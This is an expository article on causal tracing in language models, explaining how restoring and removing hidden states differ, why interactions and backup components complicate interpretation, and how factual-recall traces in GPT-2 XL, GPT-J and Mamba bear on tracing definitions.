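# Causal tracing of concept knowledge in language models when the answer depends on many prompt words

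## How causal tracing works and what it assumes about the prompt

Causal tracing is an experiment on a language model that has completed a prompt correctly. The experimenter damages the model's internal representation of part of the prompt so that the right answer becomes unlikely, then restores one piece of the original computation at a time and checks whether the right answer becomes likely again. The pieces that do this are candidates for where the model handles the relevant knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) developed the method to find where GPT models recall facts such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Causal tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

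Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing for prompts with one named subject. When a model must name the thing that a dictionary definition describes, the prompt has no such subject and the answer depends on several words at once. This makes it much less obvious which words to corrupt and how to interpret a recovered answer.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector. In GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model used in many tracing studies, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers.

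These vectors pass through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). After each layer the model holds one updated vector for every token position, and that vector is the hidden state. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state of token i after layer l, and h(i, 0) for its starting vector. Meng and colleagues give the update rule:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a(i, l) is the contribution of the layer's attention, and m(i, l) is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a hidden state deep in the model can still contain what much earlier layers added at that position.

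To compute a(i, l), attention gives a weight to each position up to and including i and combines information from those positions according to the weights. It then adds the result to the vector at i. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full algebra. The MLP uses only the vector at position i, which it passes through two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. So only attention carries information between positions. The theory in *Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in applications built on language models, relies on this fact. Whatever the model computes at "Needle" can affect the vector at a later word only through attention.

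In GPT-style models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model computes its answer from a single vector, the final token's last hidden state, which it converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary and then into probabilities. The final token's position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt, which makes it, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. Every word that affects the answer must therefore eventually affect the final token's hidden state, and this causes much of the trouble with definitions.

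### Three runs, two differences

In the first run, the experimenter gives the model the unaltered prompt and stores every internal state. Meng and colleagues' standard example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

The second run uses the same prompt, but right after the embedding step the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise comes from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. The experimenter adds no noise to the vectors for "is in downtown". The model then computes as usual and will probably get the answer wrong. The factor of three is a practical choice. Meng and colleagues found that noise of only one standard deviation lowered the correct answer's probability so little that there was hardly any loss to recover. They repeated the procedure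 with ten different draws of noise for each prompt.

The third run repeats the second, except that the experimenter replaces the damaged hidden state at one position and layer with the one stored from the first run. The later layers then run as usual, and the subject's embeddings stay noisy. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, restoring that one vector was enough, in that setting, to bring the answer back.

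Two subtractions turn the runs into measurements:

Total effect = P(answer, undamaged run) − P(answer, damaged run)

Indirect effect of h(i, l) = P(answer, damaged run with h(i, l) restored) − P(answer, damaged run)

The total effect is how much the correct token's probability falls when the prompt is damaged. The indirect effect is how much of that probability returns when one state is restored. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the undamaged run and 8.47% in the damaged one, an average total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. Individual prompts can differ greatly from this average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a GPT-J trace of "The Space Needle is in the city of" in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.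 If restoring one state raised it to 0.40, a figure invented for illustration, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the total effect.

Hase and colleagues use this fraction in their analysis, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery on every prompt. But the fraction doesn't show how large its denominator is, and when the noise barely changed the answer, a tiny change can look like a large recovery. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models weigh their sources, caps the extreme values of a similar ratio for this reason.

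Causal tracing is a type of activation patching, a family of methods that copy internal states from one run of a model into another. The copying can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring an undamaged state in a damaged run tests whether the state is sufficient to recover the answer, while replacing it with a damaged state in an undamaged run tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. One result does not imply the other. They also advise against the name "causal tracing", because some authors use it for the noise-based procedure and others for restoring in general. The narrower use fits the studies of facts and definitions.

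### Reading the grid

The experimenter repeats the third run for every token position and layer and plots the indirect effects in a grid. Each row is a prompt token, marked with an asterisk if it was noised, and each column is a layer, in order from left to right. A cell's shade shows the indirect effect of restoring the state at that token and layer. The example prompt from Hase and colleagues has nine tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of"), and the first four are noised. Tracing single hidden states through GPT-J's 28 layers would take 9 × 28 = 252 restorations for each draw of noise.

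Part of the pattern follows from the architecture and would appear whatever the model had learned. Tokens before the first noised one have identical states in both runs, so their rows are blank. The rows for words after the subject also start out blank, because their embeddings are undamaged, and restoring their states can matter only once attention has carried damage into those positions. Every cell in the last column except the bottom one is blank, because no later layer remains to pass those states to the final token. The bottom right cell, which holds the final token's last hidden state, always shows complete recovery because the answer is computed from that vector alone. Meng and colleagues therefore call strong effects at the last token in late layers unsurprising. The finding they thought new was a second bright region, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers.

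In grids for MLP and attention contributions, each cell represents a window of layers. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result near the middle of the window. A bright cell at layer 17 therefore shows the effect of restoring the outputs of layers 13 to 22 together. The cell for the next layer shares nine of those ten layers, so the overlap accounts for some of the smoothness of the bright bands. Hase and colleagues mostly use windows of five layers.

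### Choosing what to damage

Before running a causal trace, researchers must choose which tokens to add noise to. This is easy for facts because the datasets store each one as a subject, a relation and an object, so the subject is already marked. The paraphrases that Hase and colleagues use also keep the subject's exact wording. Adding noise to "Space Needle" removes nearly all the information that points to Seattle in particular but leaves the question intact. Marking the subject also lets researchers align prompts of different lengths at positions such as "last subject token" and average their grids.

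The choice of damage also determines what the trace can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that process which leader is named, but misses components that register only that the answer should be a country, because that information is the same in both prompts. Similarly, adding noise to "Space Needle" exposes states that carry the landmark's identity, but reveals little about how the model processes "is in downtown", because those words are left intact.

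So the method assumes that the key information sits in one short span and that the experimenter knows in advance which span it is. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this form of the method, adding noise of three standard deviations to all the subject's tokens and restoring states as above. Some recent work relaxes the first assumption. For facts that change over time, *PRISM Edit* (2026) damages the subject and the time expression separately and draws a map for each, since both determine the answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* adds noise to an analyst's whole presentation and restores it region by region. In both cases, the experimenters could still mark out meaningful regions in advance.

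*The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024) applies causal tracing to definitions such as "the boundary of a surface", for which the answer is "edge". "Boundary" is the most informative word, but alone it would suit "border" or "limit" just as well, and "surface" alone suggests hardly anything. Adding noise only to "boundary" would treat it as the subject and so assume the conclusion in advance. Adding noise to the whole definition avoids that choice, but then each restoration returns the state at one position while the embeddings of all the other words remain damaged. If the answer needs "boundary" and "surface" together, restoring either one alone may have little effect.

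### The reverse dictionary task

The reverse dictionary task is to produce a word from its definition. It began as a practical tool for writers who knew a word but could not recall it. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, trained neural networks for the task on the principle that the combined meaning of the words in "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa" should match the meaning of "giraffe". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used the task to test large language models, which should answer "dog" when given "A domesticated descendant of the wolf".

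In their experiments, fully scrambling the word order of a description lowered the models' performance by 18%, so order matters, but the models could often still identify the word being described. A later study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), gives two descriptions of the moon that have no word in common, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". A concept may therefore have no fixed string of tokens for the experimenter to mark, whereas every paraphrase of a fact about the Space Needle can keep the same subject.

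To make the task suitable for tracing, Aljaafari and colleagues turned it into sentence completion, with the definition first, then the template "is often referred to as:", then the answer. They added noise to tokens of the definition but not to the template. The prompt ends in a colon, which means almost nothing by itself, so if restoring a state at the colon brings back "edge", the useful information must have come from earlier in the prompt.

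They also kept only answers that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. One run of the model predicts one token, and both the total and the indirect effect are differences in the probability of that token. If a word splits into several tokens, many other words may share its first token, so the probability of that token is a poor measure of whether the model has found the concept. Predicting the second token requires another run with the first token appended, so the prompt then contains part of the answer. Xu and colleagues could accept longer words and phrases because they scored finished answers as right or wrong, which measures accuracy but gives no single probability to trace.

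The restriction probably biases the sample towards common words, which are more likely to have a token of their own. It also doesn't remove the problem of synonyms. Ferrando and colleagues point out that tokens with equivalent meanings compete for probability in next-word prediction. Few tokens compete with "Seattle" in this way, but if noise moves probability from "edge" to "border", the trace shows a loss even though the model may still have the concept nearly right.

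Tracing a definition therefore raises two questions that are easy to miss when the prompt names a subject. The first is how to divide importance between the content words, which supply the meaning, and the final token, where the model must gather that meaning before it can answer. The second is whether a bright cell shows that the knowledge is stored there, that the model needs that state, or only that restoring the state was enough to recover one word.

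## What restoring one state can show in principle

A bright cell in a trace means that restoring that one state was enough to bring the answer back, even with the rest of the damage still in place. It does not show whether the model needs that state. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this difference with two toy circuits, which also predict much about prompts whose answer depends on several words.

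Each circuit has three components. A and B feed into C, and only C feeds the output. In the AND circuit, C gives the right answer only when A and B are both intact. If an experimenter damages the prompt and then restores only A or only B, the other is still wrong, so the circuit doesn't recover the answer. Restoring C does recover it, so tracing by restoration finds only C. Removal finds all three components in this circuit, because putting the damaged version of any one of them into an undamaged run makes the answer disappear.

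In the OR circuit, either A or B is enough for C. Restoring any one of A, B or C brings the answer back. But removing just A or just B has no effect, because the other is still intact, so C is the only single state whose removal changes the answer.

Many components in a real model are less absolute than this and simply add to the result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an ADDER gate. They prove that removing finds every input of AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of OR gates, while restoring finds every input of OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of AND gates. Experimenters can therefore use both tests to sort the inputs. Those found only by removing belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. If one test has a stricter threshold for counting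 an effect, however, some ADDER inputs will be misclassified. The analysis also assumes that no other gate lies between each gate and the output.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to language models and found that OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different, necessary functions. The content words of a short definition are probably closer to the AND case, since "boundary" and "surface" each supply something the other lacks.

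### What a restored state brings with it

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical model that uses only two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention) copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer's MLP then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

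The experimenter damages the prompt by swapping in random English words. Removing parts then identifies all the working ones (both embeddings, the head and the neuron), while restoring parts identifies only the neuron. Restoring just the head's output or just the embedding of "Peace" is not enough, because they form an AND circuit, which needs both. Restoring the neuron is enough because the model computed its stored value from intact "Nobel" and "Peace". That value includes the result of everything upstream, even parts that are still damaged in the current run.

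The neuron is at the last word, so the recovery appears at "Peace", and someone reading the grid might conclude that "Nobel" matters less. The same can happen with "the boundary of a surface". "Surface" comes after "boundary", and after a few layers its hidden state may contain information about both. If restoring that state brings back "edge", "boundary" may be partly responsible. The embeddings are the only place where the experimenter can be sure that each position holds just one word.

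One way to study the imaginary circuit is to damage the words separately, with prompts of the form "X Peace" and "Nobel Y", and see which components respond to each change. Another is path patching, in which a copied state can affect only one chosen later component. Restoring two connections is enough here, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. If the experimenter instead damages everything that the circuit doesn't use, three connections have to stay intact, those two and the one from the head to the neuron. Because restoring needs only a cross-section of the circuit, a successful restoration can fail to reveal most of the mechanism.

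### Why the final token's row always climbs

Let T be the final token and L the last layer. Because the model computes its answer from h(T, L) alone, restoring that state always recovers the whole loss:

Indirect effect of h(T, L) = total effect

At the other end of the row is the final token's embedding, h(T, 0). If the experimenter added no noise to that token, the embedding is identical in both runs, and restoring it changes nothing:

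Indirect effect of h(T, 0) = 0

If a prompt's final token is undamaged, its row in the trace starts at zero and ends at the total effect, while every earlier token's row ends at zero. The final token must therefore show a larger effect than the content words in the last columns, which partly explains its dominance in published traces of definitions.

What the architecture doesn't fix is where the row climbs. Define the gain at layer l as

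gain(l) = indirect effect of h(T, l) − indirect effect of h(T, l−1)

The gain at layer l is how much more restoring h(T, l) recovers than restoring h(T, l−1), and the gains over all layers sum to the total effect. When the experimenter restores h(T, l−1), layer l still runs afterwards, and its attention reads from damaged positions. Restoring h(T, l) instead includes what layer l read from intact positions. The gain therefore measures how much it helps for layer l's attention to read from intact positions. The layer's MLP cannot produce a gain alone, because it works only on the vector at position T. A large gain at layer 20 suggests that attention in that layer brought useful information to the final token.

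Even this result needs careful interpretation when the answer depends on several words. Suppose that layer 12 adds information about "boundary" to the final token's state, layer 20 adds information about "surface", and the answer requires both. Restoring the state between those layers recovers only the information about "boundary", because layer 20 still draws on a damaged representation of "surface". The row therefore stays low until layer 20 and then jumps, showing where the last necessary information arrives but almost nothing of the earlier step at layer 12. Gains can also be negative, so the row need not rise steadily between its fixed ends.

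Removing a state has the same fixed endpoints as restoring one. Putting the damaged h(T, L), the final token's last state, into an undamaged run makes the model produce its damaged output, so the loss equals the total effect. This state is therefore both sufficient and necessary on every prompt, and passing both tests is no evidence that it has a special role in the task.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, would call such a state a causal bottleneck, a point that information must pass through to reach the output. Bottlenecks matter because the last step in a causal chain doesn't always depend on the first. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, the answer may depend on a state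 at the final token, and that state may depend on "surface", without the answer depending on "surface". Inferring dependence along a chain is safer when the chain passes through a whole hidden state, but such a state holds so much information that knowing it matters explains little.

### Two words that need each other

The two tests can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an experimenter adds noise to one, both or neither of the content words in "the boundary of a surface is often referred to as:" and measures the probability of "edge".

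| Content words left intact | Probability of "edge" (invented) |
|---|---|
| "boundary" and "surface" | 0.90 |
| "boundary" only | 0.10 |
| "surface" only | 0.04 |
| neither | 0.02 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Restoring the embedding of "boundary" in the fully damaged run raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10, an effect of 0.08. Restoring "surface" instead has an effect of 0.02. Removing only "boundary" from the undamaged run lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.04, a loss of 0.86, and removing only "surface" lowers it to 0.10, a loss of 0.80.

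The two restoring effects add up to 0.10, about a ninth of the total effect, and the two removing effects add up to 1.66, nearly twice the total. A trace would show 0.08 in the first cell of the "boundary" row and 0.88 in the last cell of the final token's row. The final token would therefore look eleven times as important as "boundary", even though removing "boundary" eliminates nearly all of the total effect.

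Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a decomposition that accounts for the discrepancy. For one component and everything that goes around it, the total effect is the sum of what the component does alone, what the rest does alone, and an interaction that appears only when both are intact. Here the interaction is

0.90 − 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.78

and 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.78 = 0.88. Restoring measures a component's effect without the interaction. Removing measures the same effect plus the whole interaction, so "boundary" gets 0.08 + 0.78 = 0.86 and "surface" gets 0.02 + 0.78 = 0.80. Removing counts the 0.78 twice and restoring leaves it out. How to share it fairly between the two words is a separate problem, which the measurements alone don't settle.

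Part of the interaction comes from measuring effects on the probability scale. Probabilities are compressed near zero and one, so two contributions that add up inside the model can look as if they depend on each other. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the same four numbers give a total effect of 6.09 and an interaction of 3.68. The interaction between the words is still 60% of the total, compared with 89% on the probability scale.

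Vaidyanathan and colleagues also bound the size of an interaction by the product of three things: how much the damage changes the component, how much it changes everything around the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the undamaged and damaged values. If that computation is a straight-line function over this range, the interaction is zero.

Their measurements on attention heads fit this. On a grammar task in GPT-2 Small where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, restoring and removing ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In another task, the model is given "John and Mary went to the store" and should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the damaged prompt only swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the damaged prompt used three different names,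 and to 0.15 with the same change in GPT-2 Medium. Heavy noise on every content word of a definition is also a large change, so there is little reason to expect restoring and removing to agree there, although these experiments replaced the prompts instead of adding noise.

### Backups and counterweights

The errors go the other way when information is redundant. If either half of a definition is enough to identify the word, the answer might have a probability of 0.90 with both halves intact, 0.80 with either half alone and 0.02 with neither (these numbers are also invented). Restoring one half then raises the probability by 0.78, while removing one half lowers it by only 0.10, and the interaction is −0.68. A researcher who tested only removal might conclude that neither half mattered much.

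Components inside a model can be redundant in the same way, and some of this redundancy appears only after a component is damaged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts. They first measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer at the final token. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and repeated the measurements.

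In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the damage, and some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing an attention layer there would therefore show only about 30% of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda think this is usually still enough to notice.

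The 70% does not hold in general. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text and compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how much that score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from head to head and from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected, so the score rose without the head.

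Possibly 30% of the measured repair involved no backup component. The model divides the final vector by a measure of that vector's length before computing its scores. Removing a helpful head tends to shorten the vector, so the division magnifies what is left, including the other components' support for the right answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups "take over" at all. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the total effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened the signal in those neurons. If a component switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat up to some point and then rise. But of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, including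 52 that changed in the opposite direction, which the paper calls counterweights. On their account, a counterweight's coupling to the signal already exists in the undamaged model, and damage only releases it.

The weaker downward push of the late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' experiment fits this account well. But the evidence for the account is narrow, because nearly all of it comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. If the account is right, restoring a signal also restores the counterweights' opposition to it, so the indirect effect is what remains after the model has partly cancelled the recovery.

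### A sufficient handle

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what follows from a successful patch. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that it identifies a sufficient handle on the behaviour, meaning that changing a set of components S shifts the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Researchers often then call S "the mechanism", which also implies that the behaviour needs S and that no other set would do, but other routes through the model may be just as sufficient.

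Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that, for a particular prompt, the output would have been different without S. To establish this, a researcher needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when S changes. Showing uniqueness also requires defining a class of possible mechanisms and ruling out the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues regard running both restoration and removal experiments as "one practical step" towards establishing these claims.

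The objection about necessity is weaker for a language model than it would be in medicine, where nobody can treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely and can intervene on it as often as they like. They can therefore test necessity by rerunning the same prompt without S. They still have to decide what to put in place of S and whether to let later components respond, and different choices can give different results. The objection about uniqueness still fully applies, because no number of successful restorations at one site rules out another site.

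Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the choice of replacement alone can make two tests disagree. In the paper's simplified model, the sign of a score decides between two answers, and each of several components adds an amount to the score that depends on the prompt. Patching a component from prompt A into a run on prompt B changes B's score by the component's value on A minus its value on B. Deleting the component from the weights subtracts its value on B from B's score, regardless of its value on A, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

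The model in Khemais's example has just two components and no backups. Each component adds 1 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so A scores 2 and B scores −1. Patching either component from A into B is sufficient to flip the answer, because it raises B's score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Deleting either component on B leaves a score of −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

The proof assumes that the contributions add up, that deleting one leaves the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the sum. Real transformers break the second assumption because removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derives the resulting error and finds the same disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching one MLP's output moved the score slightly past its target (a median recovery of 1.043) and flipped 85% of answers,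 but after an edit to the weights feeding that site, 57% of answers were still correct.

In causal tracing, removing a component means replacing its value with the damaged one, which differs slightly from deleting the component from the weights. In Khemais's example, putting a value from B into the run on A lowers A's score by 1.5, the same amount that the opposite patch raises B's. A's score is still 0.5, so its answer doesn't change. The two components' contributions are additive, but the components behave like an OR circuit because the answer depends on whether the score is above zero.

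### What running both tests repairs

With both tests, a researcher can find the AND components that restoring misses and the OR components that removing misses. The removing result minus the restoring result also measures the interaction. For "boundary" in the invented example, it is 0.86 − 0.08 = 0.78. A large positive difference suggests that the component depends on others, and a large negative one suggests redundancy.

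Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results on the John and Mary task show how much either test can miss. In GPT-2 Small, nine attention heads keep track of which name the sentence repeats. All nine are among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads when ranked by the effect of removing them, but only one is when ranked by the effect of restoring them. Another head, which copies the right name to the output, has the largest restoring effect, 2.575 on their score. Its removing effect is only 0.294, because a negative interaction hides most of its contribution.

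Neither test shows which components a given component interacts with. Earlier work had identified four backup heads that behave much like the main name-copying heads, and all four have negative interactions, as expected if they are redundant. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main group, the importance of three of the four hardly changed, while the importance of a different head, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Adding up the results for single components also doesn't give the effect of removing a group. Removing all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

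To find relationships like these, researchers have to change several components at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shortens the search by measuring the effect of removing a candidate component from the intact model, measuring it again after removing a chosen primary set, and ranking candidates by how much the effect has grown. This works only when the researcher already has a primary set to remove. Without one, the search soon becomes impractical, since even ten content words can be damaged in 1,024 different combinations at a single layer.

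## Traces of facts about one named subject

A prompt about one named subject avoids most of this search, because the experimenter can corrupt the whole name at once and test which single states, when restored, recover the answer. When Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, one position inside the name stood out, and they based their theory of where the model stores facts on that result.

### Two bright regions in GPT-2 XL

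Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, just under half of the total effect. In the Space Needle prompt, that token is "le". Meng and colleagues call the early and middle layers at the last subject token the early site, and the last layers at the prompt's final token the late site.

The 8.7-point average uses the same layer for every fact. Choosing the best layer for each fact raises the average recovery at the last subject token to about 11 points, but some of that increase is due to chance, because the experimenter chooses among 48 layers after seeing the results.

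Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in windows of ten layers. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where its best window, centred on layer 32, recovered about 8 points.

The architecture guarantees a late site for hidden states, but *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to attention outputs. It does apply in part, because restoring the final token's attention outputs in all layers at once would recover the whole loss on any prompt. The architecture doesn't determine which layers produce this recovery, so the peak around layer 32 is an empirical finding about GPT-2 XL.

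The architecture does not force the early site to exist when the subject has several tokens. A model could send information from each of them directly to the prompt's final token, and then restoring any single state inside the name would not recover much. If the subject is only one token, restoring its embedding undoes all the damage, so its row in the hidden-state grid starts at the total effect regardless of what the model has learned.

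### Freezing the MLPs

The MLP grid shows that restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token is enough to recover part of the answer, but it doesn't show whether the effect of a restored hidden state depends on later MLPs. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated the third run, restoring the hidden state at the last subject token but holding the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the damaged run. The restored state could then affect the answer only through routes that avoid those MLPs.

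Under this constraint, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. An intact early representation of the name therefore affected the answer only if MLPs in the middle layers could process it. In GPT-2 XL, the state stopped depending on these MLPs at around layer 18. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J and found that the gap between results with and without frozen MLPs shrank after layer 8. They concluded that the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 do this processing, after attention in the earliest layers has gathered the parts of the name at its last token.

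The frozen run gives evidence about a path through the model, which restoring a state alone cannot do. It is also a kind of removal test, but it takes place inside a damaged run, so it doesn't establish that the undamaged model needs the frozen MLPs. Because it freezes them all together, it also can't isolate the effect of any one MLP.

Freezing attention in the same way produced no changeover in GPT-2 XL. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the early site depends on the MLPs, because the two tests aren't equivalent. An MLP at the last subject token works on the vector that the experimenter has just restored. Attention at that token also draws on the earlier tokens of the name, which are still noisy, so much of its output is damaged even without freezing. The test would probably miss attention that brings in the rest of the name.

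### From mediation to storage

Meng and colleagues inferred a mechanism from these results. Each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes memorised properties of it. These outputs add up in the hidden state at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. On this account, the second of an MLP's two weight matrices works like a lookup table. Its input vector is a key identifying the subject, and its output vector is the value stored under that key.

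The hypothesis thus locates facts in the MLPs of the middle layers as they process the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of these MLPs could hold any fact equally well.

The traces measured mediation, meaning that the subject's effect on the answer can pass through a particular state. Since the noise hid only the subject's identity, a state that recovers "Seattle" must carry enough information to tell the Space Needle apart from other landmarks. It might already contain "Seattle", or it might contain only a clean version of the name, which later layers use to find the answer. Either would produce the same bright cell. Inferring where the fact is stored also means drawing a conclusion about weights from an experiment that changes only activations.

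The frozen runs show that the middle MLPs add something the early representation lacks, but not whether it is a set of facts or just a more usable form of the name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the vector at the subject's last token contains. They converted it into scores over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues identified the early MLPs as the main source of these words by setting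 the outputs of MLPs or attention at the subject's last token to zero.

This supports the claim that MLPs supply facts about the subject better than the traces do, although related words are not the same as the correct answer. Another of their findings fits the storage hypothesis less well. In about 70% of predictions, attention in the upper layers extracted the answer from the subject's state, and the weights of those attention heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes. This suggests that attention at the late site does more than copy, and that part of the model's information about the Space Needle may be stored in those heads.

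Meng and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by editing MLP weights, but whether a trace predicts where editing works is a separate question.

### Names with an early decisive word

Some facts don't follow the average pattern. In their appendices, Meng and colleagues compare two prompts about Microsoft products. For "NTFS", a file system, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter. For "Windows Media Player", they are at "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". For Madame de Montesson, an eighteenth-century French writer, the model seems to predict the place of death mainly from "Madame". In another prompt, no part of a musician's name is decisive, and the model apparently uses the word "performing", which is outside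 the name, to guess that the musician plays the piano.

These exceptions make sense if the early site is wherever the model first has enough information to identify the subject or guess the answer. "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft before the model reaches "Player". "Madame" presumably suggests France whoever the person is, in which case the trace shows the source of a reasonable guess based on a title. The last-token rule fails for names made of ordinary words, which are the closest thing in the factual data to short descriptions.

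Another worry is that the early site marks the end of the noise rather than the end of the name, since the last subject token is normally also the last damaged one. Meng and colleagues checked this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, probably because the added noise obscured the relation, but the early site stayed at the subject's last token. For anyone who wants to trace definitions, this is the most useful of their robustness checks, because it distinguishes the effect of where a phrase ends from the effect of where the experimenter stops adding noise.

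They also tried two other kinds of noise. One matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and the other drew each number uniformly from within three standard deviations of zero. Both damaged the answer enough for a trace, though less than the standard noise did.

### The pattern in other models

Meng and colleagues found an early site in GPT models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although its peak layer varied. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) averaged traces of city facts in four newer models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and also found a mid-layer region at the subject and a later region. Tests on models with a different design are more informative.

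Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model without attention or MLPs. They replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise, and this difference in method can itself move the peak in a trace. They found both the early and the late site. The part of Mamba that carries information between tokens had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in GPT. No part had a strong effect only at the early site, whereas MLPs in GPT do. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked each part in turn, the same part mattered most at both sites. Mamba therefore resembled GPT more in which token positions mattered than in how the components' roles were divided.

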